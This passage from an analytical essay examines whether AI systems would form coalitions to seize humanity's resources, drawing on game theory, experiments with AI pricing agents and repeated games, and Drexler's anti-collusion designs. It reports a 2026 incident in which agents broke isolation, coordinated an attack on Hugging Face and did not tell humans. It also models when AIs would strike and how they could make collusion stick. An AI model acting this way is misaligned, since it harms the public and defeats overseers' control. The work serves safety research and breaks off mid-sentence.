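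In this game, humans can always break up a pact between the AIs by offering one of them a better deal, but an AI that looks ahead may turn it down. If A leaves B for 60 units, B can win the humans over and leave A with nothing, so A may prefer to keep its 50. The game also assumes that a player who loses one round can bid in the next. If A and B use their majority to take away the humans' power, the humans can't make another offer.

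### Coalitions that cannot bind themselves

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a political struggle in which losers leave the game for good. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else and share the spoils in proportion to its members' power. The survivors then face the same choice again, and nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally.

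Suppose that humans have 5 units of power and two AIs, A and B, have 4 and 3. Any two of the three can eliminate the third. But if A and B eliminated the humans, A would have 4 of the remaining 7 units and could then eliminate B. B can foresee this, so it refuses to join. If A instead joined the humans against B, the humans would have 5 of the remaining 9 units and could eliminate A, so A refuses too. B has even more reason to refuse a pact with the humans, who would then have 5 of the remaining 8 units. No pair forms, so all three survive.

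This is the strongest formal support for the idea that competing AIs would check one another. Hanson says that members of a coalition would have to fear becoming its next victims, and here that fear is enough to protect humans without any law, goodwill or concern about precedent. The same fear reduces what humans must pay an informer. If B expects A to take everything after the seizure, joining is worth nothing to B instead of 40 units, so any credible payment from humans is better. If B thinks there is a chance t that A will let it keep its half, joining is worth 40t, so 10 units for honest work are enough if t is below a quarter.

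The protection depends on how power is distributed. If A and B are equally strong, neither can overpower the other, so they can safely eliminate the humans together. Two copies of one model with the same amount of computing power might be in this position. B could also be safe from a slightly stronger A if attackers needed a large advantage to win. If A grew from 4 units of power to 9, it would be stronger than B and the humans combined and wouldn't need a partner.

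In this model, adding more competing AIs can help humans or harm them, depending on how power is distributed. Suppose three AIs have 3, 4 and 5 units of power and humans have 10. Together the AIs have 12, enough to eliminate the humans. Afterwards, none of the three has a majority alone, and no two will combine against the third, because the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The AIs can therefore trust their coalition without binding promises, and humans lose even though they are the strongest party. If instead humans have 5 units and the AIs have 3, 4 and 10, humans and the two weaker AIs can safely unite against the strongest AI.

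All of this protection disappears if A and B can make binding commitments. If A can make itself unable to attack B later, B no longer has to fear being next, and they can eliminate the humans and divide the 100 units. Humans would need to make an equally binding counter-offer to compete. The case for mutual checking is therefore strongest while AIs cannot read one another, merge, or otherwise guarantee their future behaviour.

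Enforcement can help a coalition form, as *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) illustrates with three simple learning agents. The agents held chips that they could give to one another or discard, and those who ended up with the most split the reward. At first all three discarded their chips and received a third each. When they could sign contracts backed by punishment, pairs learned to exchange chips, so two agents got half each and the third got nothing. Agents with these contracts gave away fewer chips than agents whose contracts were fully binding, probably because partners sometimes broke the agreement.

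### Whether a breakdown would help humans

Whether a falling-out between A and B helps humans depends mostly on when it happens. If they fall out while planning the seizure, humans keep their resources and may learn of the plot. If they fall out afterwards, humans have already lost their resources, and the quarrel affects only which AI owns what. A falling-out during the attempt could be worse than either, since both AIs would by then have weapons or control of important systems.

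Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI gives humans a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, whereas a large population would include many friendly members. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict among AIs, and that their judgement depends on such conflicts being rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst bargaining failures between AIs could cause human extinction, even if each AI did what its own makers wanted. In 1962, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe.

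AIs at war with each other might also do little to spare human bystanders. Goldstein observes that enemies limit their wars through rules that apply to both sides, such as leaving each other's cities alone, and that AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own. He is writing about wars between AIs and humans, but two AIs fighting each other would have even less reason to adopt a rule that protected only humans.

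In the running example, humans expect to keep 20 of their 100 units if the pact between A and B holds. They should prefer a war between the AIs only if it would leave them with more than 20 units on average. A brief fight confined to a few data centres would easily do so, but a war fought with engineered diseases might not.

Rivalry could also make AIs strike sooner. Suppose each AI wants everything and expects to fight all the others eventually. Waiting makes an AI better able to defeat humans but gives new rivals time to appear. Say its chance of defeating humans is 1% today and doubles every year, and that all the AIs would be equally likely to win the fight among themselves. With two AIs, striking now gives it a 0.5% chance of winning everything. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, waiting six years raises this to about 2.8%. If the number triples each year, waiting one year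 lowers it to 0.33%, so the AI does best to attack immediately.

On this reasoning, the AIs with the worst prospects would attack first, and humans would see a series of failed attempts before anything more dangerous happened. Those failures might warn people, though even a failed attempt could kill many. The argument also assumes that the AIs can't share what they win, which is doubtful for reasons given earlier, and that an AI gains nothing by staying obedient. If an AI received 10 units a year for honest work, a 0.5% chance at 100 units would give it little reason to attack.

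Whether rivals survive also depends on how quickly they can defend themselves. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI disables a later one if it can prepare an attack before the other has caught up and built a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, the second AI is 15 days behind and a defence takes 3 days, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If an attack takes only 6 days and the second AI is 60 days behind, the first disables it before it catches up. Faster attacks would therefore give the leader a reason to strike early, which would leave humans facing a single AI with no rival to restrain it.

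Researchers who want to prevent wars among AIs have proposed making the AIs better at proving their intentions and keeping their promises. Clifton warns that partial progress could backfire, for example by making threats more credible. Even complete success would have a downside if the AIs were misaligned, because the same abilities would let A assure B that B wouldn't be the next victim.

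## What AI agents have done when they could cooperate

Whether A and B would keep a pact against humans depends partly on how AI systems treat one another in practice. Researchers have watched language models set prices, share points and work in large groups. Most of these experiments used small or older models and had little at stake, so they are better evidence of how cooperation among AIs starts and fails than of what the most capable systems would do.

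### Markets

Firms that sell similar products face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues let two simulated firms set prices by Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action works best in each situation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had designed them to collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, adds that they punished a rival's price cut and then returned to the high price. Other economists dispute whether such programs coordinate or merely stop trying other prices too soon. But some evidence comes from real markets. In German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when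 only one did.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the same simulated market, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The two agents couldn't communicate, yet they soon reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless details of wording affected how far above that level prices went. In their written plans, the agents mentioned a fear of price wars.

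In both studies, the two firms ran the same program. Lee tested what happens when rivals use models from different developers. Four firms, each run by a cheap model from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, set prices for 200 periods without communicating. At the competitive price of 1.33, each firm earns about 0.08 per period. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20, but a firm that drops to 1.50 while the others hold earns 0.34. Lee measured collusion by

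(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the eleven combinations that Lee tried.

| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price | Runs with a settled price (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
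| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Four copies of Claude or Gemini captured most of the extra profit a cartel could earn, without exchanging any messages. GPT's index is negative because its prices usually drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so its low profits don't indicate competition. Using models from different developers didn't reliably help customers. Gemini and Claude together formed the most successful cartel, while a market with one model from each developer ended close to competitive profits on average. Lee tested seven mixtures, and by the study's main statistical test, none of the individual differences is statistically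 significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The threat of punishment could in theory hold such a cartel together. Under the "grim" strategy described earlier, a firm tempted by the 0.34 would not undercut if the chance of another period were at least about 0.54. But the models seldom punished anyone. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, DeepSeek's price settled about six cents lower, and DeepSeek usually earned more. In four of the all-Gemini markets, prices froze at 3.00, the price at which Gemini always opened. Each firm there earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Prices stayed high largely because the models stopped changing them,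 which made it easy for another firm to exploit them.

The information a firm gives a model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price, though some needed millions of periods. Language models that were given their rivals' past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that were given summaries of their own profits, and chose a spread of possible prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. A regulator who tested only the underlying model could therefore miss collusion that appears when a firm gives the model its rivals' prices.

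Some agents have also divided a market between them, which is closer to dividing humanity's resources. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, language models ran two firms that could each sell two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) used the same kind of market and, according to Lee, found broadly similar collusion whether the two models came from the same developer or different ones. Unlike A and B, though, these firms had an obvious way to divide the market, because their costs differed.

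*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet sellers who colluded more often made less profit overall. Prices can also miss the competitive level without collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices in auction markets of language models come less close to the competitive level than prices in markets of people.

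These agents pursued the profit their owners wanted at the expense of customers they had no instructions to serve, so it is hard to say whom they betrayed. The experiments show that models can settle on a mutually profitable policy without negotiating, sometimes even when they come from different developers. They don't test whether a model would act against the people who deploy it. A price cartel can also start with small, reversible steps, whereas A and B would have to commit to a seizure before either had seen how the other would behave.

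### Repeated games

Laboratory games have no customers, so players choose only whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. The models were similarly good at strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

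The last round of these games most resembles a one-time seizure, because nothing comes after it. Nash's argument implies that nobody will cooperate in it, and only 10–20% of people do. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. If A expected B to cooperate at that rate, joining the seizure would be worth 0.57 × 40, or about 23 units, so a payment of 24 would be enough for A to inform. If A expected B to behave like Gemini 3 Pro in the tenth round, joining would be worth nothing.

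Those rates might not carry over to a plot to take humanity's resources. In its written reasoning, Claude often referred to fairness and mutual benefit, and Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake. A model that cooperates out of fairness could cooperate reliably in a neutral game but refuse to help rob anyone. The comparison between models is also rough, because the large new models played only against fixed strategies, once per condition, while the smaller ones also played one another.

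Developers also can't assume that the next version of a model will behave like the last. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four versions of Google's Flash models.

Many models behave in ways that sustain cooperation over a long series of games. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) entered models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate when provoked and forgive afterwards, and they detected within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. Other models cooperate even when a reputation can't help them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested small open models that were told their opponent would keep changing. Several still cooperated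 more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people.

Larger groups raise the problem of free-riding, in which a member benefits from what the others achieve without contributing. Economists study it with the public goods game. Each player receives some points and may put any of them into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing. Human players usually give less as the game goes on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same amount and one gave less.

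In the same study, agents could pay to punish one another, as a coalition might do to enforce cooperation. Agents did so in almost every run, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. A coalition that can punish its members may therefore do worse than one that can't.

Yudkowsky expects smarter AIs to find ways to cooperate, but more capable models did not consistently cooperate more in these games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering became free-riders in public goods games, while Affonso found that larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones of the same generation. Both results may be consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he has in mind AIs that can verify each other's promises, which the models in these games could not do.

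### Favouring copies, other AIs or humans

An AI that cared about its copies would be harder to bribe. Earlier, k measured how much A values a unit in B's hands compared with one in its own. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a public goods game that gives a rough way to look for this. Two models each received 10 points a round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the researchers split it. A point in the pot thus returned 0.8 to each player. Leaving aside any effect on later rounds, giving is worthwhile if

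0.8 + 0.8k > 1,

or k is above 0.25. A model that cared about its copy even a third as much as about itself should have given all 10 points.

Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When told to put collective welfare first, all four models gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round to their supposed selves. When told to maximise their own payoff, they gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more. These differences shrank to less than 0.7 points in either direction after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasoning before each choice. If the models had consistently cared about their copies, their contributions would have shifted in the same direction under every instruction. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested mostly cooperated more with a player described as similar, but they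 may have been predicting its choice without caring what it received.

Models may also prefer the work of other AIs to that of people. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between texts about products or research papers mostly favoured versions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over human ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined the data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The bias therefore looks more like a shared taste in prose than loyalty, but either would put people at a disadvantage when competing with AIs for a model's approval.

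Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested for loyalty more directly. They sorted 64 agents into two meaningless groups and had each agent divide points between two others. The agents favoured their own group, but the favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human. This is the reverse of what we would expect if AIs naturally allied against humans. The favouritism could return when agents doubted that the others were human.

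*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that much of the apparent favouritism arises because agents lose nothing themselves when they divide other players' points. In its ten-round games with eight agents, the fifteen models tested largely copied what they had seen their group do. They showed almost no favouritism if their group had treated everyone equally, and favoured outsiders if their group had done so. Agents also didn't move to a richer group uninvited, even when there was no penalty for moving, but many of the weaker models moved if the richer group invited them. If AI conspirators behave the same way, humans who want an informer may have to make an agent an offer instead of waiting for one to come forward.

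### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also cooperated on a large scale without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI was running many agents on separate cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

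The attack quickly drew in over 90% of the 533 agents that were already active on the agents' message board when it began. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This weakens Hanson's argument that AIs would check one another, which depends on their failures being largely independent, because here hundreds of agents failed in the same way and influenced each other.

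Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information that only the other agents could use. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little working time left and sometimes put heavy pressure on those who hesitated. METR noticed no free-riding and found that explicit trades were rare.

The agents often sacrificed less than it seems. Several volunteers believed that their own tasks were already lost, and one with plenty of time left described its remaining stake as "maybe already near zero". Another agent abandoned a risky experiment shortly before handing in its work. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task. These agents helped each other readily, but at least some of them still considered what they themselves would lose.

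Most had selfish reasons to join as well. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The system counted 97 that hoped to learn something about how their own work would be judged and 21 that mentioned helping peers or the group, with some agents in both categories. The agents had similar tasks, many of them impossible, so a discovery by one could help hundreds. Information, unlike the 100 units, can be shared without being used up, so these agents avoided the disputes over shares that could break up a coalition.

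The agents still had trouble working together. They ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work, and one suspected that whoever had changed its files was reckless or malicious. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others delegated that work further. The agents also invented rules for pausing shared work or vetoing a plan, which sometimes worked well. When the agent in charge of a shared file went silent, a teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The first agent thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky plan and went ahead when none came.

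The agents also had trouble verifying identity, because any agent could post under any name. One accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. They sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature doesn't show that the sender will keep a promise. These breakdowns came mostly from haste and confusion, and METR's account shows little sign of agents betraying the group for private gain.

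About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The incident therefore shows that separate instances with similar aims can organise themselves without human help. It is much weaker evidence about bargains between AIs that have conflicting goals and come from rival developers. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests from peers as instructions. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records because they were so long, and couldn't rule out that the model had misrepresented an incident it was involved in.

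A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, that considered telling a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, others saw no way to reach anyone, and a few took their concerns to the message board instead. Nobody had promised the agents anything for informing (w was zero, in the terms of the worked example), so the incident can't show how they would have responded to a reward. Many of them also had no obvious person to tell.

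## Conditions that make collusion hard to start

The agents in the pricing experiments met the same rivals repeatedly, and most of those in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one model that had found a way to communicate. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can avoid such conditions. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers a group of superintelligent systems that answer questions, with some proposing answers and others criticising them. Developers trust none of the systems, and each might lie to pursue its own goal. Drexler thinks the group can still give honest answers if its members differ enough and know little enough about one another.

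Drexler's later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), applies the idea to large projects. Competing systems propose plans, and humans choose among them with help from other systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, and others track budgets and deadlines. No single AI controls a whole project, so a plot would need help from systems with different jobs.

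### Drexler's conditions

Suppose that A proposes a design with a hidden flaw that would let the two AIs seize the 100 units, and that B's job is to find flaws. Each of Drexler's conditions makes it harder for A to count on B.

The first condition is competing objectives. Developers reward B for finding flaws, so B gives up a reward if it keeps quiet, and A has to offer it something better. This works only if B cares about the reward. If training left B with an unrelated goal, it might give up the reward for a share of the 100 units.

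When AI systems have different roles, A can't protect itself by winning over one colleague, because any of the critics who separately examine the design can expose it. When they have different abilities, each conspirator depends on work it can't judge. If A knows biology and B knows software, neither can tell whether the other's part of the plot would succeed.

Developers can also give each system only the information its task requires. B might then miss A's hidden offer and report the flaw, so A can't be sure of B's help. Systems that work on separate problems at separate times also can't easily tell when the others are ready to act. Drexler notes that they don't even need access to a common clock for their work.

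The 2025 essay adds limited communication to the original list of conditions. If B receives only A's finished design, the two can't negotiate shares or reassure each other. But B has to see the design to criticise it, and in Yudkowsky's example, an inspector that values paperclips is bribed through the design it reviews.

Finally, developers can run fixed models that keep no memory from one question to the next, so one system can't return another's favour or punish its betrayal. Models with different training also have less basis for predicting each other's choices.

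Drexler thinks developers would want most of these arrangements anyway. Several independent proposals tend to produce a better answer than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. But companies also want agents that remember, talk and work together for days, and most large language models learn from much of the same text. To get the full protection, a developer would have to give up some of what makes agents useful.

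Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, even in near isolation, deduce that others like them exist and decide to collude. He replies that systems this clever would also deduce that judges and competitors unlike themselves exist, and that deception is risky. That is a good reply if the AIs have something to lose, but an AI that expected nothing from honest work might take the risk anyway.

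### When more members help

Drexler wants many systems, arranged so that a plot fails unless all of them join. Suppose a seizure needs twenty AIs, and each expects to get 4 units if all of them take part. If each AI sticks to the plan with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all nineteen of an AI's partners do so is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Joining is then worth only about 1.5 units. If two AIs could split the same 80 units, each would expect 40 if both took part, and joining would be worth 38 at the same reliability.

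The result changes if the plot can succeed despite a few refusals. If it needs only seventeen of the other nineteen AIs, and those that refuse stay silent, it gets enough members 93% of the time. Twenty AIs also contain 1,140 possible groups of three, so if any three could carry out a seizure, adding AIs would mostly add opportunities for collusion. One of Drexler's critics makes a similar point about dictators, who keep their inner circles small because a larger circle gives a rebel more people to recruit.

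Adding more AIs also does less to prevent collusion when the AIs make similar decisions. If twenty copies each have a 95% chance of colluding, all twenty might collude 95% of the time. Drexler accepts that copies may collude, and says that for some purposes developers must treat several copies as a single source of information.

### How patient a cartel must be

Economists have a standard measure of how group size affects collusion without a contract. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, consider n firms with equal costs that sell the same product and share a monopoly profit of π each period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If δ is the discount factor, sticking to the high price pays when

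(π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. Two firms can therefore sustain the monopoly price at any interest rate up to 100% per period, but twenty can do so only up to about 5%. Each additional firm reduces what the others earn by colluding and increases what a firm can gain by undercutting the rest. Regulators seem to share this view. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that the European Commission's merger decisions treated tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two similar firms.

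A threshold of 0.95 is easier to meet when periods are shorter. Twenty AIs that dealt with one another every second could meet it easily. If firms compete only every T periods, the threshold rises to (1 − 1/n)^(1/T), so two firms that compete every tenth period need a discount factor of 0.93 instead of 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk, which made contracts larger and less frequent. Each supplier then had more to gain by undercutting the others, and any punishment would come later.

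The prospect of replacement has a similar effect. If a newcomer has a probability ρ of driving out the existing firms each period, their effective discount factor falls from δ to (1 − ρ)δ. Twenty firms then can't sustain the monopoly price if ρ is above 0.05, however high δ is. The same would be true of twenty AIs that expected their developers to replace them and didn't care what their successors received.

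If the firms never expect to meet again, they have no future profit to lose, so undercutting always pays. Drexler's memoryless systems are supposed to be in this position, with each answer a separate, final decision.

### Collusion in a single meeting

Removing agents' stake in the future may not be enough to prevent collusion. Christiano shows why with a game in Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*. Every day, two agents can each steal a cookie worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other gains 1. Interfering always seems worthwhile, so it seems that neither agent will steal.

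Christiano then takes away the agents' ways of colluding one at a time:

1. If they can make commitments, each can promise to stop the other's theft if and only if the other stops its own. Both then steal every day.
2. If they can't, repetition can do the same job. Leaving each other alone earns each agent 1 point a day. An agent that steals and also interferes gets 2 points once, and nothing afterwards if the thefts then stop. Collusion therefore pays when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it does for two firms.
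3. If they meet only once, they may still collude by reading each other's reasoning, communicating, or simply knowing how the other thinks.
4. If none of that is possible, one may be able to simulate the other.

The cartel threshold therefore doesn't apply to AIs that can make binding commitments. Twenty programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves could collude in a single interaction, however heavily they discounted future gains.

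Christiano still doubts that collusion is inevitable, because developers can choose what training rewards. If training scores each decision only on its immediate result, it favours a model that stops the current theft, even if the model gets fewer cookies later. He supports this with a mathematical guarantee for gradient descent, but the guarantee covers only problems where small improvements always lead to the best solution, which isn't true of neural networks. He concedes that training might instead produce an agent with its own goals, which could collude. He also advises against combining agents with conflicting long-term goals, because he expects them to pursue a compromise among those goals. Drexler's conditions are therefore most convincing for systems that aim only to do well on their current answer.

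### Tests of numbers and diversity

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these conditions in a simulated market. Every seller was a small open model from DeepSeek, and each market ran ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. The competitive prices in the table follow from the paper's demand formula.

| Number of sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price |
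|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| 5 | Never settled | 1.51 | 1.31 |

Collusion became slower and weaker with more than three sellers, though three did better than two and reached the full monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues describe prices with five sellers as only 3% above the competitive level, but they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Their five-seller figure is an average of the lowest price in the final round, and even that was about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers.

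Some differences between sellers also weakened collusion. Two matched, patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller was told to consider only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. When a language model competed against a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

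A difference in ability had almost no effect. When one model had fewer than half as many parameters as the other, prices took longer to settle but still ended 21% above the competitive level. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow. The models were closely related, so a wider gap might matter more, though Lee's strongest cartel combined models from two developers. The evidence here gives more support to Drexler's case for separating what systems know than to his case for varying how capable they are.

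Hiding information makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two "grim" players can cooperate only if their discount factor is at least 1/(1 + m), where m is the probability that a player notices the other's defection. This minimum is 0.5 when they notice every defection and 0.91 when they notice one in ten.

Hidden information matters more in large groups. Suppose each member defects by accident 1% of the time, and everyone learns only whether anybody defected. In a group of two, nobody defects by accident 98% of the time, but in a group of 1,000 somebody almost always does, so a deliberate defection rarely changes what members learn. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that cooperation becomes impossible when the information available per member is too small compared with the members' impatience. Punishing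 the whole group, as a price war does, works in a large group only if members are extraordinarily patient.

Large groups can still cooperate if they can identify and punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is Quebec's government-approved maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. It monitors their sales and can search their sugar shacks, impound their syrup and ultimately seize their farms. A large coalition of AIs would need comparable powers over its members and have to use them without humans noticing.

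A few unreliable members can also keep a whole group from cooperating. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky study a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players meet anonymous partners at random, some of whom may always defect. Cooperation is impossible if players are sufficiently unsure how many such partners there are. Developers might use this by adding systems that always refuse to collude. But the result depends on anonymity, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident began signing their messages within days.

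### Drexler's dispute with Yudkowsky

Drexler complains that researchers have neglected arrangements like his because they assume AI systems would collude. He agrees with Christiano that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and wants its defenders to state them. When Yudkowsky repeated his argument that twenty superintelligences would find a way to avoid betraying one another, Drexler answered that rejecting a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that general claims about "smart entities" don't provide one. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so the failure of a different arrangement isn't a counterexample. But developers need more than that claim, because they have to recognise a safe arrangement before they rely on it.

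Yudkowsky granted that some set of twenty superintelligences must exist in which one would betray the rest. He also found it plausible that relatively weak systems, trained by current methods, would fail to cooperate. But he asked what anyone would do with such weak systems, since they would have to achieve something decisive because other developers might build stronger ones six months later.

Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He answered that systems Yudkowsky calls weak could still be excellent at limited tasks in engineering and planning. Humans could use them to design and build defences, and to test those defences against attacks planned by other AIs. The defenders would move first and could gather far more resources than any later attacker, so whatever stronger AIs then planned would have limited effect.

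This answer depends on timing. AIs might design defences in weeks, but factories and secure computer networks take longer to build, and less careful developers might produce more general systems in the meantime. Yudkowsky also objected that AIs checking one another for deception have to think about deception and other minds, just as conspirators do. He would rather use one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, though he expects that to fail too.

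Another participant in this discussion finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but agrees with Yudkowsky about unrestricted two-player arrangements such as debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. He expects collusion there to become almost certain as the AIs become superintelligent. The mathematics of cartels supports this distinction, since two players need the least patience to collude and each has only one partner to worry about. Making debate a constant-sum game should rule out collusion, but Christiano notes that the players' goals are only nearly opposed, because both might score well if they could change the set-up.

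The same participant also favours roles in which lying would achieve little. For example, an AI might suggest where a search program should look for a solution, while the program guarantees that any solution it returns is correct. A bad suggestion would slow the program but couldn't lead it to return a wrong answer.

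## Rewards for informing and penalties for colluding

Developers may not be able to prevent every plot among AI systems, but they can try to get its members to betray it. Competition authorities have decades of experience doing this with cartels, which are also secret pacts that each member can gain by breaking.

### How leniency breaks a cartel

A leniency programme spares or rewards the first member of a cartel to report it. The US Department of Justice introduced one in 1978, but few firms applied, because officials had wide discretion and firms couldn't tell how they would fare. In 1993 the department made full amnesty automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that nobody was yet investigating, and applications rose more than tenfold. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel of European truck makers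 that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* explains why cartels are vulnerable. A lone criminal can avoid witnesses, but cartel members have to coordinate and monitor each other, so each ends up with evidence against the rest. They also can't enforce their agreement in court. An authority therefore only has to make betrayal more profitable than loyalty for one member, which takes much smaller penalties than making collusion unprofitable for the whole group.

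In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2004) proposes that only the first cartel member to inform should benefit. If a betrayed partner could also come forward and have its fine cut, it would have less to fear from betrayal. He also proposes paying the first informer out of the other members' fines. In theory, if fines are high enough, this deters every cartel without any inspections.

Paying the reward out of the fines also stops members from taking turns reporting each other for profit. Suppose A and B stage a plot, A reports it and B is fined 20. A reward of 30 would earn the pair 10 each time, but a reward paid out of B's fine can't exceed 20, so they gain nothing.

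### When suspicion is enough

In the running example, joining the seizure is worth 40 units to A if it trusts B, and less if it doesn't. A penalty lowers the value further. Suppose that B informs with probability r, and that a colluder whose partner exposes it loses F. Staying silent is then worth

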